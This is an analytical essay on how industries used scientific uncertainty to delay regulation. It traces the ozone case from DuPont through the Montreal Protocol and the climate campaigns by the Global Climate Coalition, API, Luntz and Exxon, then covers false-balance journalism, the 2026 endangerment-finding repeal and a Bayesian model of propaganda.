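The estimates changed so much mainly because chemists remeasured in the laboratory how fast several reactions occur and added other reactions to their models. An opponent of controls could argue that the science was too unsettled to justify regulation, and that by the early 1980s the problem looked smaller anyway.

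The first argument was weaker than it seemed, because every one of these reports predicted a loss and they disagreed only about its size. An official who would have accepted the cost of controls to prevent a 3% loss had no reason to wait for scientists to settle whether the loss would be 3% or 16%. The second argument was better, because a smaller loss justifies less spending. But it depended on trusting the models, and in 1979, when they predicted a large loss, DuPont had dismissed all such figures as based on "a series of uncertain projections".

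Because estimates of ozone depletion had fallen and the Reagan administration was less sympathetic, EPA's proposal went nowhere and DuPont stopped funding research on alternative chemicals. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, explained that the substitutes could never compete with cheaper CFCs. Nobody would develop substitutes without regulation, and the lack of them made regulation look expensive, so the delay sustained itself.

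### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Halley station had fallen by more than a third. NASA's satellite had also recorded low values, but its software had flagged the lowest as probable errors. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) gives the lowest reading as 194 units in 1979, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. Nobody had observed a value below 220 before 1979.

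None of the Academy's estimates had allowed for anything like this. The models left out reactions that help chlorine destroy ozone. These reactions happen on the surfaces of ice clouds, which form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic stratosphere. The uncertainty in the models had always meant that they might greatly underestimate ozone loss, but the Alliance had treated it only as a reason to wait.

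DuPont's point about total global ozone was also less reassuring than it sounded. Suppose 3% of the Earth's surface loses 40% of its ozone for two months of the year. The global average for the year falls by only 0.2%, which is easy to miss among natural fluctuations. A company that demands evidence of a change in the global average can therefore say truthfully that nobody has found any, even while a large hole opens over one region.

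After the discovery, scientists still disagreed about the cause. Some blamed chlorine from industry, while others proposed natural explanations such as changes in the winds. DuPont changed its position before they had resolved the dispute. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran models similar to those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). CFC use was growing again because refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than offset the American ban on CFC sprays. With that growth included, nearly every scenario they ran produced significant ozone loss.

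In September 1986 the Alliance and then DuPont supported an international limit on CFC production. They did so before measurements had tied CFCs to a loss of ozone, relying on projections of the kind DuPont had rejected in 1979.

DuPont wanted to hold production at existing levels, but EPA officials said that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from accumulating. By a rough calculation, if the air contains 15 years' worth of emissions and 1% of it breaks down annually, that breakdown offsets only 15% of each year's emissions. The other 85% accumulates, so chlorine would have kept rising for decades under a freeze.

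### What the negotiators didn't know

Governments had agreed in the Vienna Convention of March 1985 to cooperate on research, but they set no limits on CFCs. On 16 September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which did. Scientists had good reason to believe the basic theory by then. They knew that CFCs were accumulating, they had studied the reactions in the laboratory, and they had detected chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. But a demanding official could still have pointed to several gaps:

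- Nobody had established what caused the Antarctic hole.
- Scientists had not agreed on whether ozone was declining in the rest of the world.
- Nobody had shown that more ultraviolet light was reaching the ground where people lived.

On the day the Montreal Protocol was signed, instruments on a NASA research plane flying from southern Chile showed that chlorine monoxide rose sharply where ozone fell. The results became public about two weeks later. In March 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, confirmed the link with chlorine and reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7 to 3% over parts of the northern hemisphere, with winter losses of up to 6%. The negotiators would have had much better evidence if they had waited six months, but they had no way of knowing that.

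### A treaty that expected to be wrong

The preamble to the Protocol speaks of "precautionary measures", but the negotiators still had to decide how far to go on incomplete evidence. They started with modest limits and made them easy to change:

- **First steps.** Industrial countries would freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, cut it by 20% from mid-1993, and by 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries had ten more years.
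- **Scheduled reviews.** Expert panels would assess the science, technology and economics in 1990 and at least every four years after that.
- **Adjustable targets.** If the parties could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of their consumption could tighten the limits. The change would then bind every party without a new round of ratification.

The treaty also included an unusual provision that the 50% cut would take effect unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Inconclusive evidence, which had allowed production to continue before 1987, would now let the cut go ahead. Anyone who wanted to stop it by casting doubt on the science had to convince enough parties to win the vote.

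Scheduled reviews also let governments respond to calls for more research without delaying cuts to CFCs. They had fixed dates on which to use what they learned. If the theory turned out to be wrong, they could relax the limits, having spent relatively little.

Starting with a 50% cut would have been a serious mistake without the reviews, because it fell well short of the 85% needed. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the transition. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996.

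### DuPont keeps its promise, eventually

In February 1988, three US senators wrote to DuPont and asked it to honour its 1975 promise. Heckert refused in a letter of 4 March. He said that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts, and that nobody had measured how much CFCs contributed to any observed change in ozone. Measurements from aircraft had already linked chlorine to the Antarctic hole.

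The Ozone Trends Panel, whose only industry member was McFarland, published its findings on 15 March. Nine days later, DuPont announced it would aim for a total phase-out of the most damaging CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* called this a dramatic reversal and reported the company's view that the treaty's 50% cuts were not strict enough.

DuPont said that science alone had driven the decision, and one official testified that nobody had discussed its financial effects all week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this, arguing that the company had effectively chosen its course in 1986, when it began moving toward substitutes, and that it expected the panel's report to speed up regulation anyway. The dates partly support both accounts. The commercial plans from 1986 help explain why DuPont could give up CFCs so easily, but not why it defended them on 4 March and gave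 them up on 24 March.

The promise still did little to limit the damage. American CFC production for most uses continued until the end of 1995, twenty years after the advertisement. In January 1990 a DuPont official defended HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs, and advised Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon replace them everywhere. By 1991 the company accepted limits on the most damaging HCFCs, and its executives were urging EPA to phase out CFCs faster and warning against delay.

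### Why the campaign failed

Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise profit. The American spray ban had left the industry with too many factories, and CFC prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the expertise to make them. But customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs, so regulation could make the business more profitable. Users had little reason to object to the higher price, because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

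It also helped that fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the industry. Once DuPont, the largest, changed sides, the others had trouble arguing that substitutes were impossible. But profit alone doesn't explain DuPont's decision, because European producers had similar long-term interests and still resisted. They accepted limits only at levels that would let output keep growing.

One important difference was the threat of American regulation. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, it told EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and thereby endanger health. This test did not require a measured effect, and it was the same kind that Congress adopted for air pollution after the fight over leaded gasoline. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued EPA in 1984 for failing to follow up its 1980 proposal,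 and a settlement committed the agency to decide by November 1987. Steed and the Alliance's director thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted. An international treaty would at least bind their European competitors too.

The ozone hole made action more urgent. A hole is much easier to picture than a declining trend, and Maxwell and Briscoe consider it a political trigger even though its cause was still in dispute. But it can't explain the spray ban or the Vienna Convention, which both came first. Peter Haas, in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), gives more credit to an international network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who gathered evidence and helped governments and companies decide what to do. His account fits those early steps better, though similar networks have worked on other problems with less success.

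Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States supported the treaty because its expected benefits to the country far exceeded its costs. EPA estimated that compliance would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits worth $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, acting made sense if there was more than a 0.6% chance that the danger was real. The benefits lay far in the future and depended on how much CFC production would otherwise have grown, but even if EPA had overstated them twentyfold, the threshold would have been 12%. EPA also estimated benefits of $1,363 billion if the United States acted alone, so the country did not need to be sure that others would cooperate.

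These estimates came too late to explain DuPont's change of position in 1986, and governments don't always accept a good bargain. But the estimates show that a demand for measured depletion was far stricter than the costs justified. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary, but one successful treaty can't show whether it would have failed if any one of them had been missing. The best evidence is the contrast with Europe, which suggests that the prospect of profit mattered much more once DuPont expected regulation.

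### A slow recovery

The Protocol's reviews have continued on schedule. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. Experts have since released the executive summary of the next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, as NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) explains. (NOAA is the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.)

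Some recent reports give later dates. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used to make other products could delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) also puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s. On either timetable, the ozone layer will take many decades to recover from gases that most countries stopped making long ago.

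The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather, which strengthened the winds that trap cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-destroying chemicals in the atmosphere were still as high as in 2000.

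## Climate change and the demand for certainty

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat in the atmosphere and warms the planet. Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992 to deal with this warming. Article 3 rejects the demand for certainty by adopting the weaker version of the precautionary principle: "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason for postponing" precautionary measures, although these should be cost-effective.

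But the convention set no binding limits on emissions, so companies could keep selling fuel as before while governments argued. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 would have required the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level. The treaty needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

### The coalition's primer

Carmakers, electricity companies, manufacturers, and oil and mining companies had already formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on greenhouse gas emissions. The coalition's *Communications Program* (1995) warned its board that the April talks in Berlin had started a process that would lead to targets and timetables for developed countries.

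In December 1995 Lenny Bernstein of Mobil drafted a primer on climate science for the Global Climate Coalition. The Climate Files archive entry *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* quotes his conclusion that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect, and for the potential impact of human emissions on climate, "is well established and cannot be denied". He also examined "contrarian theories" that explained warming in other ways, and wrote that they raised interesting questions but did "not offer convincing arguments against the conventional model".

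Bernstein wrote of a *potential* impact and did not claim that scientists knew how much the planet would warm. A coalition member could honestly have used the remaining uncertainties he described to argue for modest first steps. His account gave much less support to the argument that the warming was probably natural.

According to Climate Files, members of the coalition removed the language acknowledging scientific agreement and cut the five pages on contrarian theories before releasing the primer. In the same month, the coalition's year-end bulletin suggested that natural warming was likely and cited Patrick Michaels and Richard Lindzen, two scientists whose arguments Bernstein had found unconvincing. Both were genuine climate researchers, but quoting them was selective sharing because the coalition left out a rebuttal that it knew its own adviser had written. The draft came to light years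 later, when lawyers obtained it in car dealers' lawsuits over vehicle emission rules.

### A plan for victory

In April 1998 Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association, circulated a plan for influencing opinion on the Kyoto Protocol. The plan, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998), lists the people who worked on it, including employees of Exxon, Chevron and the Southern Company, an electricity producer. Steve Milloy also took part for The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which Philip Morris had helped set up to fight the findings on secondhand smoke.

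The team wrote that it would achieve victory when average citizens and the media recognised "uncertainties in climate science", when coverage reflected "balance", and when people promoting Kyoto on the basis of existing science seemed "out of touch with reality". The team could meet all these conditions without showing that greenhouse gases were harmless.

The team also explained why it preferred doubt to arguments about cost. Opponents of Kyoto had mostly said that it would be expensive, which made it too easy to portray the United States as putting its own lifestyle above "the greater concerns of mankind". Cost is a legitimate consideration, since expensive measures justify requiring stronger evidence. But people who oppose a measure because of its cost have to say how much harm to others they would accept to save the money. Arguing that the harm is doubtful lets them oppose the measure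 without answering that question.

A survey of 1,100 "informed Americans" encouraged the team. Fifty-eight percent of respondents said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after being told that "some scientists believe there is not enough evidence" to blame long-term climate change on human activities. Some scientists did believe this. But the team did not report what people said after hearing how many scientists disagreed, so the survey is weak evidence of how a real debate would have gone.

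The plan had three main budgets:

- **Media, $600,000 plus advertising.** The team would recruit and train five scientists who did not have "a long history of visibility" in the climate debate, brief science writers and supply newspapers with opinion columns.
- **A data centre, $5 million over at least two years.** It would offer a "sound scientific alternative" to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, and could pay for research and advocacy.
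- **Direct outreach, $300,000.** The team would brief members of Congress and state officials, and send materials to schools.

The team proposed to measure progress by counting, among other things, the share of news articles that raised questions about climate science and the number of radio appearances by doubting scientists.

Somebody leaked the plan within weeks, and a member of the House attacked it on 27 April (Congressional Record, 1998). Walker had called it a draft, and his team still had to raise the money, so it is much better evidence of what these people wanted than of what they did. It also can't explain the Senate's hostility to Kyoto, because senators had already voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that spared developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. When President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, he cited both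 economic harm and "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge".

### Frank Luntz's memo

The Republican pollster Frank Luntz similarly advised politicians to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". According to CorpWatch's *USA*, a reprint of a *Guardian* report from March 2003, he reasoned that if voters come to believe that scientists have settled the question, "their views about global warming will change accordingly". Like the petroleum institute's team, he thought economic arguments worked badly on ordinary voters.

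Writers disagree about when Luntz wrote the memo. Grist (2010) calls it a 1995 memo, and Big Think's *The Luntz Memo and the Framing of Climate Change* dates it to 1997 or 1998. The surviving version can't be that old, because in it Luntz discusses Bush's November 2001 decision to accept a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water. Most historians date the memo to 2002.

Luntz confirmed in a 2006 interview, Frontline's *Frank Luntz*, that the passage was his. He said he had begun the underlying research in 1995 and written most of the document in 1997 and 1998, when "the science was uncertain", and that he would no longer include the paragraph. He may well have carried an old paragraph over into a newer memo, but his defence is weaker because the science had advanced by the time that memo circulated. In 2001 the IPCC concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the previous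 fifty years' warming, and the US National Academy of Sciences, reviewing the subject at the White House's request, broadly agreed. Luntz wrote in the memo that the scientific debate was "closing [against us] but not yet closed", so he was advising politicians to stress uncertainty that he expected to disappear.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon had employed climate scientists since the late 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), tested how well these scientists had predicted the warming that followed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academics, and the scientists had taken the other four from outside research.

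Supran and colleagues compared each projection with observed temperatures from its year of publication to 2019, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. They first compared the warming per decade. Because a forecaster can understand the climate well but guess wrongly how much fuel people will burn, they also compared the warming relative to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trapped. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between it and the observations included zero.

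| Test | Of 16 projections | Of 12 separate graphs and tables |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 10 passed (63%) | 10 passed (83%) |
| Warming for the heat trapped | 12 passed (75%) | 9 passed (75%) |

The study's headline figure of 63 to 83% accuracy comes from this test. Vague projections have an advantage on such tests, because wide error bars are more likely to include the truth. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated skill scores, which compare a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no change. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does no better than the forecast of no change scores zero. The 16 projections averaged 67% on warming over time, so their errors were typically about a third as large as those of a forecast of no warming. The company's own models averaged 72%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988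 scored 38 to 66%.

What the company's scientists thought in 1982 matters more than whether their projections later proved right, because nobody then could check a projection against temperatures from 2019. On average they projected 0.20 degrees Celsius of warming per decade, with an uncertainty of about a fifth in either direction, which is much more definite than "we cannot tell". They also expected scientists to be able to detect human-caused warming by about 2000, give or take five years.

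In 1988 an Exxon public affairs manager drafted a position paper recommending that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions and/or justify drastic measures". Whether drastic measures were justified depended partly on their cost, so Raymond was entitled to his own view on that. His claim about predictions is much harder to defend, because Exxon's scientists had been making reasonable ones for about twenty years.

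Exxon responded to the study by saying that people who say "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". Its spokesman pointed to a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge cleared the company of misleading investors and praised its staff's diligence. That case concerned how Exxon accounted for the future cost of climate rules, and the judge wrote that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

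In a Massachusetts lawsuit, the company's lawyers made a better argument, that critics quote its old documents selectively. The 1982 briefing that contains one of the best-known projections also told managers, correctly, that there was not yet unambiguous evidence that the Earth was warming. Five of the twelve documents with projections were published papers, so Exxon did not keep all its science secret. Supran and colleagues are not neutral, since two of them have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. But anyone can check their arithmetic against the original graphs, and the contrast they draw does not depend on secrecy. Exxon's executives described far more uncertainty to the public than the limited amount its scientists attached to their projections.

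### Balance in the newspapers

The petroleum institute's team wanted "balance" in the news, and reporters were already inclined to provide it. The journalism magazine Nieman Reports describes how reporters who feel obliged to cover both sides can end up passing on the impression that Luntz wanted to create.

Maxwell and Jules Boykoff measured the result in *Balance as Bias* (2004). They read a sample of 636 articles published between 1988 and 2002 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and sorted them by how they treated the human contribution to warming:

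| Treatment | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and purely natural explanations | 53% |
| Both explanations, with emphasis on the human contribution | 35% |
| Mostly doubt about the human contribution | 6% |
| Only the human contribution | 6% |

Few of these articles denied that people were warming the planet. But someone who read mostly the first kind would have thought scientists were evenly divided, and formal models of balanced reporting suggest this impression can mislead even careful readers.

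The Boykoffs' figures don't show that the industry's campaign caused the balanced coverage. Such coverage became common around 1990, long before the petroleum institute's plan, and reporters needed only a few willing doubters to produce it. Some of the early balance was also fair, because in 1990 the IPCC itself thought scientists were unlikely to detect a stronger greenhouse effect unequivocally for another decade or more. By 2001 equal treatment was much harder to justify.

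Maxwell Boykoff found in a follow-up, *Flogging a Dead Norm?* (2007), that by 2005 and 2006 American newspapers no longer diverged significantly from the scientific consensus. In the 2011 report *Climate Shift*, Matthew Nisbet found that about nine in ten articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and CNN's website still reflected the consensus in 2009 and 2010, when sceptics were publicising emails stolen from climate researchers. The *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion pages were a notable exception. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined 4,856 articles from 2005 to 2019 in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They rated 90% as accurate about the human contribution to climate change, with lower figures for several conservative papers.

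Better reporting did not lead quickly to legislation. A bill to cap American emissions passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate the following year. If false balance had been the main obstacle, its decline would probably have helped more, although voters who had read years of falsely balanced articles may have kept their doubts.

### Why a wide range can favour acting

For decades, scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Opponents of emissions limits treated this wide range as a reason to wait. But if damage grows faster than temperature, uncertainty about warming raises the expected damage, which can strengthen the case for limits.

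Suppose damage equals the square of the warming. If warming will certainly be 3 degrees, the damage is 9. If there are equal chances of 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, average warming is still 3, but expected damage is (2.25 + 20.25) / 2 = 11.25. The bad outcome adds more damage than the good outcome removes. In general, under this rule:

expected damage = (average warming)² + variance of the warming

The variance of 2.25 accounts for the whole difference. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argued more generally in 2014 that greater uncertainty about the climate strengthens the case for cutting emissions.

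But greater expected damage does not by itself make a policy more valuable. The official also needs to know how much of the damage the policy would prevent. Consider one policy that cuts warming by a third, whatever it turns out to be, and another that always removes exactly 1 degree:

| | Certain 3 degrees | Equal chances of 1.5 and 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage with no policy | 9 | 11.25 |
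| Damage prevented by cutting warming by a third | 5 | 6.25 |
| Damage prevented by removing 1 degree | 5 | 5 |

If the policy costs 5.5, an official who is certain of 3 degrees should reject it. An official who faces the wide range should adopt the first policy but not the second. Cutting emissions is closer to the first, because much of the uncertainty is about how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of carbon dioxide. If the climate responds strongly, each tonne of avoided emissions prevents more warming.

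The argument can fail in several ways:

- **The doubt lowers the average.** The petroleum institute's team questioned whether the climate was changing at all, which is different from widening the range around 3 degrees. If the official gives a 20% chance to no warming and keeps the equal odds of 1.5 and 4.5 for the rest, expected damage falls back to 9. With a larger chance of no warming, it falls below 9.
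- **Damage levels off.** Suppose a coral reef worth 10 dies at 2 degrees and further warming can't hurt it. Under a certain 3 degrees the loss is 10, but under equal chances of 1.5 and 4.5 it is only 5.
- **Waiting would settle the question cheaply.** The economist Charles Kolstad found in a 1996 model that the value of learning more before making an investment that nobody can undo could outweigh the difficulty of removing greenhouse gases once emitted.

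How fast damage grows as the climate warms is uncertain, particularly at temperatures higher than people have ever experienced. Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that small chances of catastrophic warming could dominate cost-benefit analyses of climate policy if their probability shrinks more slowly than the damage grows. William Nordhaus replied that this result depends on special assumptions about how likely the extremes are and how much society would give up to avoid them. Neither thought uncertainty was a reason to avoid limiting emissions.

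### The endangerment finding

In 1999 a group of organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, partly because it thought the science was too uncertain. Massachusetts and other states challenged the refusal, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the agency.

Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's definition of an air pollutant. The EPA therefore had to judge whether they "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare", the test Congress had adopted after *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. It could not decline because some features of climate change were uncertain, unless the uncertainty was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment". Justice Scalia objected that nothing in the Act stopped the agency from putting off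 a judgement for other sensible reasons, and that the agency had in effect said the science was too uncertain.

Under Stevens's standard, opponents of regulation who pointed to something scientists didn't know about clouds or ocean currents now also had to explain why that gap prevented a judgement about danger.

EPA published its endangerment finding in December 2009, concluding that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions, and EPA made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas operations. When industry groups and several states sued, the D.C. Circuit upheld the 2009 finding in 2012, writing that "the existence of some uncertainty does not, without more, warrant invalidation".

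### The 2025 report and the attempt to reopen the science

In early 2025 the Department of Energy assembled a Climate Working Group of five scientists known for criticising mainstream climate research. Their report, published that July, argued that many models predict too much warming and that carbon dioxide may do less economic harm than commonly believed. EPA relied on the report when proposing to withdraw the endangerment finding. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program dates the proposal to 1 August 2025. Most of the main arguments the program lists concerned the agency's legal powers, but EPA also argued that it had "insufficient reliable information" to conclude that emissions from American vehicles contribute to a danger.

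The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence independently and published their conclusions in September. They wrote that the 2009 finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time" and that the evidence for it was now even stronger. Further research had resolved many of the uncertainties of 2009, and the committee described the evidence of harm as "beyond scientific dispute".

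Two environmental groups had meanwhile sued over how the Energy Department set up its working group. Federal law requires advisory committees to meet in the open, release their records and include a fair balance of views. On 30 January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts entered a judgment that the department had violated all three requirements. He did not decide whether the five scientists were right about the climate, but the judgment made their report a risky basis for a rule that opponents were certain to challenge.

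### A repeal on other grounds

EPA finalised the repeal thirteen days later, on 12 February 2026, and abolished the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles along with the finding. It said it had not relied on the working group's report. It now argued that the Clean Air Act had never given it the power to regulate vehicle emissions in order to address global climate change.

Doubt was less useful this time partly because the default had changed. Before 2009, inconclusive evidence left emissions unregulated, but by 2025 the finding and the vehicle standards were already in force. Courts expect an agency that contradicts its own earlier findings of fact to give good reasons. To rely on doubt, EPA would have had to persuade judges that the evidence had become too weak to support a reasoned judgement, just after the National Academies had concluded that it had become stronger.

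EPA had reasons to give up on the science beyond expecting to lose. The proposal had already relied mainly on legal arguments, which could achieve more for the administration. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program points out that if the courts agree that the Act gives EPA no authority to regulate greenhouse gases, later administrations won't be able to regulate them under it either. A ruling that the evidence was too weak in 2026 would have left a new administration free to return with better evidence. Climate research also can't rebut an argument about what Congress authorised.

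EPA has a serious case for repealing the 2009 endangerment finding. Congress wrote the Clean Air Act's vehicle provision with smog and other pollution near its source in mind, and the agency reads it as covering only pollutants with direct local or regional effects. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, a legal summary, names two Supreme Court decisions the agency draws on. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance. Transforming the car industry is arguably such a question, and the Act does not mention global warming as a reason to do it. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. EPA also argues that emissions from new American vehicles are too small a part of the problem for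 regulation to make a worthwhile difference.

Opponents reply that the Supreme Court settled the main point in 2007, when it held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under this law. In *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* (Nilsen, 2026), Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor who worked in the Obama White House, says the administration is offering a "rehash" of arguments that lost then. The argument from small contributions also resembles Ethyl's claim that exhaust lead had to be dangerous by itself, which the D.C. Circuit rejected in 1976. EPA can answer that American regulators could reach most sources of lead, whereas most greenhouse gases come from other countries.

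Not all oil companies wanted the repeal. Nilsen reports that major industry groups, including the American Petroleum Institute, had not fought to overturn the finding. Without federal regulation, they might face differing state laws and more lawsuits over climate damage. Freeman thought a weak EPA with weak rules would suit them best.

### The case in court

Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued on 18 February 2026, the day EPA published the repeal, as did a separate group of young people. Twenty-four states and a number of cities and counties sued in March. In April many of the same opponents also asked EPA to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on technical analyses it performed after the public comment period had closed.

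The D.C. Circuit has moved slowly. Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, reports that an order of 22 April set deadlines only for preliminary motions and postponed the main briefs. Menton supports the repeal of the endangerment finding and suspects the judges of stalling. In mid-August, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science, complained that the court still had not scheduled those briefs. Lotshaw (2026), in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, reports that on 5 October a panel refused to suspend the repeal while the young people's case continues.

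The repeal therefore remains in force, and new cars face no federal greenhouse gas limits while the judges consider the case. The repeal's supporters still want a quick decision, because a new president could try to restore the finding if the Supreme Court hasn't endorsed EPA's reading of the law by early 2029.

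## Whether doubt changes decisions: models and experiments

Company memos are good evidence of what the campaigners wanted, but much weaker evidence that the campaigns worked. Researchers cannot observe whether warning labels would have arrived sooner without the cigarette companies' research committee in the 1950s. In a mathematical model, they can remove the propagandist and leave everything else the same, as Weatherall and colleagues did in 2018.

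### A propagandist who passes on only real results

The model works like this:

1. There are two options. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds 55% of the time, but nobody knows whether its success rate is 55% or 45%.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in B. In every round, those who think B is better test it a fixed number of times, say on ten patients. The others stay with A and produce no new evidence about B.
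3. The scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule.
4. Policy-makers run no tests. They start out sceptical, giving B less than a 50% chance of being better, and each of them reads the results of some of the scientists.
5. The propagandist sees every result and sends the policy-makers only those in which B did worse than A.

In the tobacco case, A is roughly carrying on as before and B is treating cigarettes as dangerous.

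Suppose a policy-maker thinks there is a 25% chance that B is better, then reads a study in which B succeeded 6 times out of 10. That result is about 1.5 times as likely if B's true rate is 55% as if it is 45%, so her estimate rises to 33%. If B had succeeded only 4 times, her estimate would have fallen to 18%. Small studies of a slightly better option will often produce results like the second by chance, and a propagandist can mislead her with those results alone.

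Weatherall and colleagues ran about 1,000 simulations for each setting and looked at those in which the scientists reached the truth. Without a propagandist, the policy-makers lagged slightly behind the scientists. With a propagandist, the policy-makers often became nearly certain that A was better, although no scientist had made a mistake and every result the policy-makers saw was genuine.

### The arithmetic for a 55% success rate

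A short calculation from the model's assumptions shows why. Weatherall and colleagues do not report the figures below. The calculation uses the natural logarithm of the odds that B is better, because the effects of independent studies on this number add up.

Each success raises the log-odds by 0.20, the logarithm of 0.55/0.45, and each failure lowers them by the same amount. B averages one more success than failures in ten trials, so reading one study adds 0.20 on average. But about 26% of ten-trial studies have more failures than successes. If the propagandist passes on all of these and nothing else, he lowers the log-odds by an average of 0.16 per scientist in the field, including scientists whose studies he can't use.

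With 20 scientists testing B, the propagandist subtracts 3.18 in each round. A policy-maker who reads 15 of them directly gains 3.01, so she drifts away from the truth. If she reads 16, she gains 3.21 and drifts very slowly towards it.

| Trials per study | Studies that point the wrong way | Average gain from reading one study | Average loss per scientist in the field | Scientists out of 20 she must read to approach the truth |
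|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 16 |
| 100 | 13% | 2.0 | 0.16 | 2 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 20 | 0.001 | 1 |

The loss hardly changes between 10 and 100 trials, because misleading results become rarer but each one is more convincing. The gain grows tenfold, so the propagandist is much less effective when studies are larger.

Small differences in each round add up quickly. A policy-maker who starts out 25% sure that B is better and reads ten of the 20 scientists will typically put that chance at about one in a thousand after five rounds of ten-trial studies. Without the propagandist, she would be more than 99.9% sure that B is better.

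Part of the propagandist's influence comes from repetition. The policy-maker reads an unfavourable study herself, then counts it again when he sends it to her. If she could spot the duplicates, reading 9 of the 20 scientists would be enough, instead of 16. Weatherall and colleagues also ran simulations without double counting and found the same pattern, though the propagandist had less influence.

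More research doesn't necessarily protect the decision-maker. If she has time to read the work of only ten scientists, increasing the field from 12 scientists to 13 makes her drift away from the truth instead of towards it, because the extra scientist produces more results that point away from the truth, which the propagandist can send her.

### Many small studies and one balanced reporter

In a second version of the model, called biased production, the propagandist runs his own experiments on B. He tests B as honestly as the scientists do but publishes only the experiments with unfavourable results. Weatherall and colleagues found that he should always divide his trials into the smallest possible studies.

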